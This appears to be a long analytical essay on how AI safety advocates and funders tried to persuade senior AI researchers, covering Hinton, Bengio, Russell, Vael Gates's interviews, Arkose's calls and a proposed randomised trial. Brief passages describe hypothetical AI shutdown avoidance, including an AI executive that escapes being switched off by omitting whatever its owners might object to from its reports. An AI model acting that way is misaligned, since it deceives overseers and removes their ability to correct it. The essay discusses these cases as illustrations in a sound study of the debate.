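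Hinton, who gave the keynote, talked to Bostrom as the meeting ended. He expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. The one exception he gave was a baby, which can control its mother because she is biologically wired to respond.

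By 2015, Hinton already accepted much of what sceptical colleagues denied, so Bostrom had little left to teach him about control. But Hinton saw no reason to think the problem was urgent, and he enjoyed the work. Bostrom's question about why he did the research was a good one because it exposed the conflict between that research and Hinton's beliefs. Hinton answered candidly and continued the research for another eight years.

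### What alarmed Hinton in 2023

Hinton's alarm grew out of a technical project to make AI use less energy by designing systems that worked more like the brain. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that these systems used less power but performed worse as they became more brain-like. For about 50 years, he had believed that making machines more like the brain would improve them.

He concluded that digital systems have an advantage no brain can match. Programmers can make many identical copies of a neural network and give each one different data. Each copy calculates a gradient, which is the set of small changes to its connections that would reduce its errors. Every copy can then apply the average of all the gradients, and so learn from data that only one of them has processed. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to share what they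 learn by talking. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May with explaining the point well, and puts human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, someone speaking without a break would need about 800 years to convey a trillion bits.

ChatGPT also impressed Hinton by explaining why jokes were funny, which took more reasoning than he had thought possible a few years before. He estimated that AI might surpass people in five to 20 years and told Toronto Life that he had suddenly decided he was wrong.

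In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton says he became acutely aware of the danger at the beginning of 2023. Around March, he began talking to other people who were frightened, including Roger Grosse, a computer science professor at Hinton's own university who also worked at Anthropic. They encouraged him to go public. Hinton then decided to leave Google so that he could speak freely, and his warning appeared on the front page of the New York Times in early May.

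By this account, the conversations affected what Hinton did in public but not what he believed. They took weeks, whereas Bostrom's challenge had no visible effect in eight years. Grosse had the advantage that Hinton was already alarmed and only needed to decide what to do about it. Hinton was also unusually free to act, since he was 75 and had already meant to retire at that age. When Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press at Google, warned Hinton that he might overshadow his other achievements, Hinton said that the best thing to do with a good reputation was to squander it, since "you can't take it with you when you're dead".

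### Russell's own route

No advocate seems to have converted Russell. TIME's *Stuart Russell* says that he became preoccupied with the question "What if we succeed?" around 2013, but he had been asking something similar for much longer. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances in AI.

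A 2013 email from Human Rights Watch did persuade him to act on a different danger, autonomous weapons, and he became a prominent supporter of a ban. He probably found this easier to act on than a warning about superintelligence, because armed forces already had the components and a ban was a specific policy to support.

Russell's main technical idea came to him during a sabbatical in Paris. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article based partly on an interview with him, describes him riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's Agnus Dei. It struck him that AI ought to serve human experiences like that one. Nobody can write down exactly what makes such a moment valuable, he reasoned, so designers should build a machine to be uncertain about what people want and to keep learning from them, rather than give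 it a fixed objective.

A small calculation shows why this might help with the off switch. Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the machine waits, and the owner knows which case is true and will switch it off in the bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine built to serve its owner therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. But someone has to build this uncertainty into a real system, and the benefit disappears if the machine comes to rely on its own judgement more than its owner's.

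Russell was already worried before the Metro ride and had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013. De Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, also writes that Russell was already thinking about methods of control. The ride gave him a research problem that he could work on as a computer scientist. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley to pursue it.

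### When a funder came to ask

On 28 February 2014, Alexander Berger and Jacob Steinhardt spoke to Russell on behalf of GiveWell, which was investigating AI risk as a possible cause for donors. Berger was a senior research analyst at GiveWell. Steinhardt, whose posts later topped Gates and Burns's ratings, was a graduate student at Stanford. They wanted an eminent computer scientist's view on how serious the danger was and why his colleagues paid it so little attention. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), summarise his answers.

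Russell told them that the reasons for postponing the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because many areas of AI were advancing quickly and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He thought powerful AI would probably be good on balance, but that its effects could vary enormously. He compared AI to nuclear power, which society tolerates only if it seems safe, and argued that reckless deployment would lose all the benefits.

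He gave several reasons for his colleagues' indifference. Some did not take the subject seriously because it had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe who mostly lacked technical credentials. Some saw warnings as a technophobic attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems. But he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, an agreed way to turn the worry into questions researchers could answer.

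As a remedy, he proposed that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two, then spend a few years publishing a framework and some first results. The American government's science funders might then pay for a full programme, but he didn't think they were likely to before that. He also suggested consulting four other people, among them Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had led the sceptical AAAI panel.

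GiveWell's staff learned more from consulting Russell than they could have by trying to persuade him, and he didn't need persuading. They came away with a diagnosis, a proposal and a list of names, two of which would have led them to people who had examined the question and mostly disagreed. The weakness of the method is that Russell already advised CSER, so if they had asked only him, they would have heard why sceptics were wrong from someone who was not a sceptic.

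### Why the earlier conversations failed

The belief that human-level AI was remote was the biggest obstacle to persuasion, because it made every other part of the argument seem unimportant. Bengio and Hinton both held it, as did Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher who once gave a reply to a talk by Bostrom and remained unconvinced. Etzioni told The New Yorker that much of the disagreement was about timescale, and that as a scientist he wanted to see the evidence, which an advocate could hardly provide in a conversation.

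Russell tried to weaken this belief with a story about physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered that atoms store vast amounts of energy, dismissed the idea of getting power from them as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When he visited Rutherford about it, Rutherford threw him out. The story is a good warning against confidence that something is impossible, but AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In 1967 the pioneer Marvin Minsky was convinced that machines would match almost all of human intellect within a generation. Krueger thinks such disappointments led researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded and to concentrate on narrower tasks like driving.

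The lack of research they could take up probably mattered almost as much. A professor who agreed with everything Tallinn said in 2012 would still have had no research to start. Russell and Bengio, who were on different sides at the time, both saw this difficulty. Bostrom's frustration at the Royal Society suggests that he did too, since he asked the audience for an effort but spoke mainly about why it was necessary.

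Fear of colleagues' opinions explains less about eminent scientists than one might expect, though it did affect people lower down. David Duvenaud, another computer scientist at Toronto, began to specialise in AI safety in about 2021. He worried that his students would struggle to find jobs and that he would seem like "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". But Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018 and could have said almost anything. Krueger's experience also suggests that the taboo was not the main cause, because most people still didn't change what they did after it weakened. By about 2016 open mockery had become less common, and strangers at conferences would politely tell him that his work sounded interesting, then go back to talking about their own.

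Krueger was a master's student when he argued with Bengio, and Hobbhahn's experience with professors suggests that this worked against him. Russell's standing earned his book a careful reading, but the book, like Krueger's emails, did not change Bengio's research. A more senior persuader would therefore probably have got a better hearing in 2015, but with much the same result.

### Andrew Ng's refusal

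In 2016, Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep learning team who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared fears of extinction by AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction, he wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful extinction risk. But he respected some of the people who disagreed with him and felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, so he promised to speak to a few of them and report back.

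At Halloween, Ng (2023) reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that the people he had sought out worried that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He said he couldn't prove that it wouldn't, but he also couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't lead aliens here to destroy us. He added that the fear was already doing harm, since some high school students had become reluctant to enter the field.

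This is about as good a hearing as an advocate can hope for. Ng, a sceptic, listened because of the famous signatures, but he rejected what he heard. He doesn't name the people he spoke to, so nobody can check how well they put the case.

His complaint about vagueness is reasonable, because an engineer asked to prevent a failure needs to know how it would happen. His comparison with aliens is weaker, because several companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, while nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth. Advocates also don't need him to prove that extinction is impossible, because Price's argument about the harm of ignoring a warning applies to improbable dangers too. Bengio's essay describes a similar disagreement in 1939 between Szilard and Enrico Fermi over the chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a ten per cent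 possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

A year later Ng was still unconvinced and had turned to explaining why others believed in the danger. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng (2024) suggested that warnings attract attention and investors, and can lead to burdensome rules for a company's competitors. He also thought that people who had made mild warnings grew more alarmist because they felt obliged to stay consistent. That may be true of some of them, but a scientist who has dismissed the danger for years also has a position to defend. Ng himself invests in AI companies. Hinton had already answered the suggestion about money in a post that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely. His reply is fair, though somewhat weakened because he was due to retire.

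### Whether the earlier conversations did any good

Neither Bengio nor Hinton changed his work for years, but both became alarmed within months of ChatGPT's release. Hinton attributes his alarm to his own research. Talking to them may have been useless until AI systems improved, or the earlier arguments may have prepared them to understand what they saw.

Bengio's account supports the second view. He told the podcast that five or ten years earlier he might have said that people would just build AI to do what they wanted. He learned from Russell's book that this was harder than it sounded. He said that once his timeline shortened as well, it was like "one plus one equals two".

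To see the effect, suppose someone estimates the danger over the next 20 years by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives in that time by the chance that people would lose control of it. The percentages below are invented, though the chances of arrival roughly follow Bengio's old and new timelines.

| What the scientist has met | AI arrives within 20 years | People would lose control | Estimated danger |
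|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the book nor ChatGPT | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| The book only | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| ChatGPT only | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 45% |

While AI seems remote, the book adds only two percentage points, too few for anyone to notice in the scientist's behaviour. After ChatGPT, it adds 36. An observer watching for changes at the time would wrongly attribute the whole effect to ChatGPT.

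But the table leaves out the possibility that someone who hadn't read the book by 2023 would have read it then. Bengio read a good deal about AI safety that spring, and could have picked up the missing half of the argument in a few weeks. In that case, Russell's book saved him a little time but made no lasting difference. If he hadn't read it earlier, though, he might not have gone looking for that argument, and might have admired GPT-4 as a triumph for his field and carried on as before.

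Hinton's case is less help in deciding this, because he already had the half of the argument about control in 2015 but may have worked it out for himself. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and was not alarmed. He maintained that machines would have no destructive urges unless people built them in, and according to Hinton, LeCun also thinks a cat is more intelligent than current AI. LeCun's case shows that ChatGPT alone was not enough, at least for someone who rated it so low. Ng had seen both the new systems and the arguments, and was not persuaded either.

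Better evidence would come from comparing professors who had serious conversations with advocates before November 2022 with similar professors whom nobody had approached. If the conversations prepared people to change their minds, the first group should have done so sooner or in greater numbers in 2023. Advocates tend to approach people who already seem sympathetic, so a fair test would have to choose at random which professors they approach. If 20 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other changed their minds, the test would need about 140 professors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a single scientist, emails from early 2023 would be more informative than later interviews, because they would show whether the scientist mentioned old arguments before any new reading.

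Russell's book more likely than not helped persuade Bengio, but there is much less reason to think that Krueger's emails did. Krueger may have mattered more because ten years of argument had put him in a good position to act once eminent people agreed with him, even if it had done little to persuade them. Bengio thanks him, among many others, at the end of his essay, so Krueger, his former student, was evidently available while Bengio was rethinking his position. Krueger also says that he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Bengio and Hinton signed. Grosse was useful to Hinton in much the same way, and advocates would miss such contributions if they counted only the professors they converted.

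### Bengio and Hinton as advocates

Both men were soon trying to persuade others. Hinton discussed the danger with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, over a two-and-a-half-hour dinner. When he took questions at the University of Toronto that autumn, he advised students to work on AI safety and mentioned Grosse and Duvenaud as researchers who already did, according to U of T News' *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023).

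Bengio went further and changed his own research. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding. Fortune describes it as building a safe, "non-agentic" AI, one that does not pursue goals by acting in the world, to help check the systems that large companies make. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff at the leading laboratories to resign, which meant asking them to question the value of their own work, as he had found so hard to do himself.

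## What follow-up surveys of one-on-one conversations found

Bengio, Hinton and Russell are unusual, and most of what is known about how they changed their minds comes from their own recollections. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 less famous AI researchers in February and March 2022 and later asked most of them what had changed. Gates went on to found Arkose, a nonprofit that held 311 similar calls before it closed in 2025. The two projects provide figures for about 400 conversations.

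### The 97 interviews

According to *Interviews*, a page on Arkose's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. The other five came from recommendations. Gates's email offered payment and described a study of how active researchers saw AI and the future of their field. It didn't mention AI safety. That omission raises an ethical question, but it makes the data more useful because people couldn't accept or refuse based on their views of AI safety.

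Gates recalled that usually fewer than one in 20 of the conference authors responded, so 92 interviews would have taken at least 1,840 invitations. Gates thought those who did respond were friendlier than average, wanted the money or had time to spare.

Most were early in their careers. Their average age was 31, and 38 were PhD students. Three were full professors, two were associate professors and ten were assistant professors.

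The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with the researcher's own work, their hopes and worries about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then described the progress since 2012, up to GPT-3, and asked whether machines would ever be able to do every current human job, and when.

Gates's main example was an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics, so Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates then used the same example for the argument about the off switch. If the AI needs its owners' approval and they want a one-page memo, it can avoid a shutdown by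 leaving out whatever they might object to.

Tallinn and Gates made much the same points, but Tallinn was openly trying to win scientists over. Gates presented the points as arguments for the researcher to judge, which probably made it easier to disagree.

### What the researchers objected to

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that machines of this kind would eventually arrive, though many expected it to take more than 50 years. Fifty-five of the 97 called the argument about designers' intentions valid, and 55 said the same of the argument about shutdown. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid even once. At least 18 people called the argument about intentions both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

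The researchers who rejected that argument often said the field would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI. Some pointed out that humans don't reliably do what other people want either. Others expected companies to test systems before releasing them, or designers to choose a better objective. Still others thought a system could be safe without perfectly matching its designers' intentions. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that nobody would design an objective that led to this behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would be watching for it.

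Testing and oversight are perhaps the best of these replies, since engineers make most other things safe that way. Gates's memo partly addresses them, because a check is not much use if the system controls what the checker sees. The appeal to ordinary progress is harder to assess. Companies have good reason to fix an AI that ignores its instructions today, but they may not notice a fault that doesn't appear until a system is powerful enough to get away with it. The comparison with humans seems the weakest, because a person with bad aims usually has limited power and many other people to restrain them.

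Among 19 computer vision researchers, 57 per cent never accepted the argument about intentions, compared with 30 per cent of the 19 who worked on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning researchers train systems with rewards, and may have seen more systems earn rewards in ways nobody wanted. But Gates described the comparisons between fields as chaotic and distrusted most of them.

Some people changed their position during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that machines able to do every human job would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when such machines might exist. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews, checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial. The transcripts are better evidence than participants' recollections, though giving a date when an interviewer asks for one is only a small concession.

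### What they reported five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask permission to publish their anonymised transcripts. Gates also asked them to answer yes or no to whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who answered, 42 (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15 per cent) reported a new action.

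If the four who didn't reply were unaffected, the figures fall only to 49 and 14 per cent. Gates never sent these questions to the other eleven researchers, who had agreed in advance to share their transcripts. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), six of the eleven were conference authors, and Gates had selected the other five individually. Those five were generally more senior and had thought about alignment much more than the others. The follow-up therefore left out some of the people who most resembled the scientists Tallinn wanted to reach.

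The question about beliefs didn't cover which way they had moved, so the 51 per cent of respondents who reported a lasting effect had not necessarily been persuaded. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 21 (45 per cent) reported a lasting effect, as did 21 (60 per cent) of the 35 who had not. Those who had not accepted the argument may simply have found the discussion interesting, as Gates and Shermohammed suggested, and some may even have become more confident that the argument was wrong.

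None of the 12 people who reported new actions in the follow-up had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Seven had said they weren't, and the other five had given no answer, perhaps often because Gates hadn't asked. None of the 11 follow-up respondents who had expressed some interest reported doing anything new.

Eleven people are too few to show that an expression of interest means nothing. If each had a 15 per cent chance of acting, the chance that none of them would is 0.85 to the power of 11, or about 17 per cent. Most of the interested people had also said that they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Russell had described this difficulty to GiveWell eight years earlier, and an hour-long Zoom call was unlikely to remove it.

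Gates also didn't ask what the new actions were. They might have included reading a paper or adding a lecture to a course, which a researcher could do without wanting to work on alignment. So the 15 per cent is probably an upper limit on the share of respondents who changed their research.

Gates and Shermohammed acknowledged two weaknesses in the study. Gates had avoided asking some questions, including the one about working on alignment, when people seemed uninterested or frustrated. The labelling of answers was also somewhat haphazard. One person who knew what the study was about did most of it, and Gates didn't check all of it. Both problems make comparisons between groups unreliable, including those between people who accepted the arguments and people who rejected them. They matter much less for the 51 and 15 per cent figures, because all 86 people received the same questions and their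 answers needed no interpretation.

The interviews contain only weak evidence about senior academics. Gates thought older people with established careers would resist change more because they had worked out their views in greater detail. But the researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and work at higher-ranked universities. Eminence may therefore be less of an obstacle than age or habit, though Gates and Shermohammed tested many such relationships and some would have appeared by chance.

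Five full and associate professors are far too few to show how often such professors take a new action after a conversation. Even if all five had answered the follow-up and none had taken a new action, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate all five would answer no about one time in 20.

### Arkose's calls

Gates thought the interviews had gone well. Arkose received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and began making calls that December. Gates made roughly the first 150 calls, then handed the organisation over to Victoria Brook in the summer of 2024.

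Arkose openly recruited experienced machine learning researchers and engineers to work on the risks of advanced AI. According to its closing statement, Brook or Gates used a call to introduce the risks, relate safety research to the person's own field, and suggest jobs, grants or training. They could then introduce the person to one of 41 expert advisers, and 114 people set goals for Arkose to follow up. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of the people had only one.

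Arkose often stressed to academics that safety was a serious field whose papers appeared at the best conferences and whose researchers could get funding. It discussed currently open grants with professors in particular. This approach is very different from Tallinn's gorilla analogy, and probably better suited to someone who has to fund a laboratory.

Arkose emailed invitations to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. Even at 200 a week, it would have sent more than 15,000 invitations over the 18 months and received about 360 responses. Only 179 calls came from these emails, so each call may have taken nearly 90 invitations. The response rate fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after Brook took over. Arkose attributed this partly to having written to the most promising people first, and partly to Brook's working in Britain while many of the researchers were in America.

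The people who talked to Arkose were often already interested in AI safety. By May 2025, 62 per cent of the calls had come from cold emails. Arkose judged that 46 per cent of the people on those calls, or about 29 per cent of all calls, had no prior knowledge of AI safety. Most of the others were referred or applied on their own, and knew more about the subject.

Two professors allowed Arkose to quote them by name on its website, and neither seems to have needed persuading. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had already realised that his research goals resembled those of the alignment community and wanted help finding his way around it. Wolfgang Slany, a professor at Graz University of Technology, was glad to talk to someone who shared his concerns. Arkose helped them much as Grosse helped Hinton, since they were already worried and needed help deciding what to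 do.

### How many people the calls affected

In its closing statement, Arkose reported that 78 per cent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 per cent gave feedback, so about 126 of 311 people reported this effect. The true figure could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if the call accelerated no non-respondent's involvement, to 88 per cent, if it accelerated all of theirs. It is likely to be closer to 41 per cent, because people who benefited from a call have more reason to give feedback.

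Most of the reported effects were small. After 161 calls, Arkose published a breakdown of 86 replies. About 53 people thought the call had brought their work forward by up to three months, and 12 thought it had done so by three to twelve months. Three reported a significant change of direction, and that number was the same after 115 people had replied.

| Reported effect | Number who said yes | Share of those who answered | Share of everyone asked, if the silent were unaffected |
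|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews: lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% | 49% |
| Gates's interviews: new action at work | 12 | 15% | 14% |
| Arkose, all 311 calls: faster involvement | about 126 | 78% | 41% |
| Arkose, first 161 calls: more than three months faster, or a change of direction | 15 | 17% | 9% |

If we take the middle of each range and count non-responses as zero, the estimated average gain is about one month per call, excluding the three people who changed direction. Arkose put its costs at around $1,000 a call, but if it spent nearly all of the $683,000, the true figure is about $2,200, including the website and start-up costs. That would still be cheap for a month of a senior researcher's work, and Arkose called speeding up a professor by one to three months "a great outcome". But a person can only speed up work they would have done anyway. Bringing in someone who would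 never have worked on safety is worth much more, and few of the callers reported anything like it.

Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call, and an earlier funding request gives some results from 12 replies. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are the most valuable outcomes Arkose reported, but it didn't say how many people it had sent the form to. If mainly the most enthusiastic people replied, we can't infer much about everyone else. Arkose later published a graph of further six-month answers. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes and publications, it replied that privacy made it hard to share specific successes.

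By May 2025, Arkose needed another $200,000 to continue for a year. Several funders had told it that it nearly met their bar, but none funded it, and it closed soon afterwards. Brook said funders had given little or no explanation. She guessed they might fear that a poor call would put senior researchers off the subject. Arkose had acknowledged in its earlier request that a few people found their calls actively unhelpful, and that getting someone to change their research in mid-career might be "just too hard to do".

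Arkose's closure doesn't prove that the calls failed, since funders turn down many good projects. But Arkose offered to show donors more detailed results in private, and the funders who looked at them evidently weren't impressed enough to fund it.

### Why the answers may mislead

Neither project had a control group. Some of Gates's interviewees would have changed their views between March and July 2022 without an interview, since they worked in a fast-moving field. Arkose's calls took place while Hinton and Bengio were publicly warning about AI. Someone who had just booked a call about AI safety was probably going to do more in the area anyway.

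Both organisers asked people to judge what would have happened without the conversation, which is very hard to do. Bengio could not remember how much attention he had paid to Krueger, even though their contact went well beyond a single call. People who enjoyed the talk might well have answered yes out of kindness, since Gates was asking about Gates's own influence and Arkose asked immediately after giving them free help.

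Asking for the same estimate before and after a conversation is better, because it at least shows the direction and size of any change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

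Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so being more worried at the start doesn't explain why none of them went up. Ten is a small sample, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, but the result is a reason not to assume that professors will respond like newcomers. The survey also had no control group, and Kestin and Soares measured opinions within a couple of hours, so some of the change may have worn off by the following week.

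### A trial with professors

Medical researchers have long measured the effects of one-to-one persuasion on busy professionals. Since the 1980s, health services and universities have sent pharmacists and others to talk to doctors about prescribing, a method they adapted from drug companies' sales representatives. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies of such visits, some to individual doctors and some to groups. It excluded studies that measured only what doctors thought, which would also rule out everything Gates and Arkose reported.

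Of the 36 studies with the least risk of bias, 25 found a significant improvement in at least one prescribing habit. The median change was four percentage points in the intended direction. A few programmes did much better, but many combined the visits with other help, such as reminders or data on the doctor's own prescribing. Even four points may be optimistic for an AI safety advocate, who asks a professor to reconsider years of research because of a disputed argument, while a visitor who discusses antibiotics can point to good evidence and ask for a change in a routine decision.

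Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving animals' lives, ran the nearest existing trial of career advice. It invited 68 of 134 applicants, chosen at random, to a one-hour call. Six months later, the share of people who reported each of several actions, such as starting a new role, was about ten percentage points higher in the invited group, but their attitudes hadn't changed more than the others'. Another organisation reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant differences. People who had been refused a call were less likely to complete the later survey, which may have distorted the comparison. To partly address this, the charity checked people's jobs on LinkedIn.

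The organisers of a trial with professors would have to decide when to randomise them. *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing* reports a Belgian trial that randomised 3,529 general practices before inviting any of them for a visit. The doctors didn't know about the study, and the researchers measured prescribing from reimbursement records. This design works very well if most people accept the invitation. If only 2.3 per cent accepted, as with Arkose, a conversation that raised the share of professors who act from 5 to 15 per cent would raise the share in the whole invited group by 0.23 percentage points. The trial would need about 144,000 professors in each group to detect that difference.

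The organisers should therefore recruit the professors first and randomise them afterwards. Field has already assigned AI researchers to different readings at random, so this approach is workable. The professors would agree to a paid study of AI's future that included a conversation and later surveys. Half would discuss the danger from advanced AI with an advocate. The other half would spend the same time on another subject, such as how universities should use AI, and could talk with an advocate after the trial. Both groups would be exposed to the same news and new models, so an event like the release of ChatGPT would no longer be a rival explanation for a difference between their views.

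The number of professors the trial needs depends on the size of the effect the organisers want to detect. The figures in the table are for a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, assuming that 5 per cent of professors would take some visible step towards safety research without the conversation.

| Assumed effect of the conversation | Share who act afterwards | Professors needed in each group |
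|---|---|---|
| 15 points, as if the interviews had caused every new action that Gates's respondents reported | 20% | about 75 |
| 10 points, similar to the animal charity's calls | 15% | about 140 |
| 4 points, the median in the studies of doctors | 9% | about 640 |

A sensible trial might have 150 professors in each group. It would probably miss an effect of four percentage points, but it could show whether results like Gates's were mostly real. It could also detect a fairly modest change in belief. If individual changes on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 160 professors per group would be enough to detect an average difference of a quarter of a point.

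Recruiting 300 professors would be difficult but possible. The organisers would have to invite 6,000 at a response rate of 5 per cent, or about 13,000 at Arkose's rate. There may not be enough established professors of machine learning, so the organisers would probably have to include physicists, statisticians and philosophers. This would also make the group more like the people Tallinn approached. At $1,000 per conversation and $500 for each professor's time, the trial would cost about $450,000, which is less than Arkose's first grant.

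The organisers should measure belief, public support and research separately. Someone other than the advocate should ask professors about their beliefs before the conversation, then six months and two years after it. Public letters and articles are easy to count. Assessors who don't know which group each professor was in could compare the professors' papers, grants and new students' projects over the following two years. A shorter trial would miss most of the papers. The analysis should include every professor, even those who cancel the conversation or stop answering surveys. Public records make that possible for most outcomes.

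Even a good trial would measure only an average, and advocates may care more about rare successes. Persuading one scientist of Yoshua Bengio's standing might matter more to them than a small change in 300 other professors, and there are too few such scientists for a randomised trial. But before meeting one, an advocate could write down what the scientist has said and published about AI risk, and how likely they seem to act on it within two years. If advocates kept these notes for every meeting, including the ones that came to nothing, they would at least know how often they had succeeded.

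## Objections to funders courting scientists: money, independence and candour

Some critics would object to these conversations even if a trial showed that they worked very well. A funder may own shares in the companies under discussion, can reward a scientist for agreeing, and doesn't always say what the conversation is for.

### Grants and agreement

When Tallinn told Price about the danger from AI, he could pay for a research centre, and he later did. The prospect of funding gives a scientist in Price's place a reason unrelated to the evidence to agree, or at least not to argue too hard. This worry applies less to Price and Rees, who had secure positions and did not adopt Tallinn's estimate of the risk, than to people with less security. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that academics are "always craving funding" and that its abundance had probably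 influenced junior faculty moving into the field.

Money can also change what a field appears to believe without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are worried about extinction, and that one in ten of each group would normally write about it. Readers then see two worried authors and eight doubtful ones. If donors pay for 15 of the worried researchers to write about it, readers see 15 worried authors and the same eight doubters. Everyone is still writing what they believe, but the minority opinion now looks like the majority one.

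The donors' best reply is that nobody else would pay. British and European research councils turned down CSER's early bids, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that American federal agencies still have limited interest in funding alignment research. Most organisations in the field therefore turn to donors who are worried about AI. The best known, Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A department can keep a subject out by never hiring anyone to study it, and a grant lets a scientist study it anyway. This reply was strong in 2012, when there was probably no alternative to Tallinn's money. It is weaker when one donor supports much of a field, because a researcher who annoys that donor has few others to ask.

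Industry money also biases researchers, in the opposite direction from safety funding, and there is far more of it. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. People avoided starting projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A donor worried about AI risk may therefore be correcting one bias while adding another, but this doesn't make the field impartial, and each side can cite the other's funding as a reason for distrust. A professor who depends on neither side for money is the most useful judge of the argument, so a funder who wants an honest opinion would do well not to offer that professor a grant.

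### What happened to two critics

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp of CSER published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They thought the field relied too much on one outlook, which combined utilitarianism, hope for a technologically transformed humanity and concern for the very distant future. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected scepticism.

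Cremer wrote that she and her co-author lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, whether donors would stop funding them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. Some reviewers judged the arguments on their merits and helped improve them. Others told the pair that the community already welcomed criticism, then, by Cremer's account, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars privately warned the pair that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

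Cremer said they did not know whether these fears were justified, and did not describe any donor withdrawing a grant. This is also one side's account of a bitter dispute. But a donor can influence a field without threatening anyone. If a senior scholar wrongly guesses that a donor dislikes criticism and tells a younger colleague so, the colleague may keep quiet. Price had complained that scientists lose standing by taking a disreputable warning seriously. Cremer and Kemp seem to have met a similar reaction when they criticised the warning among people who took it seriously.

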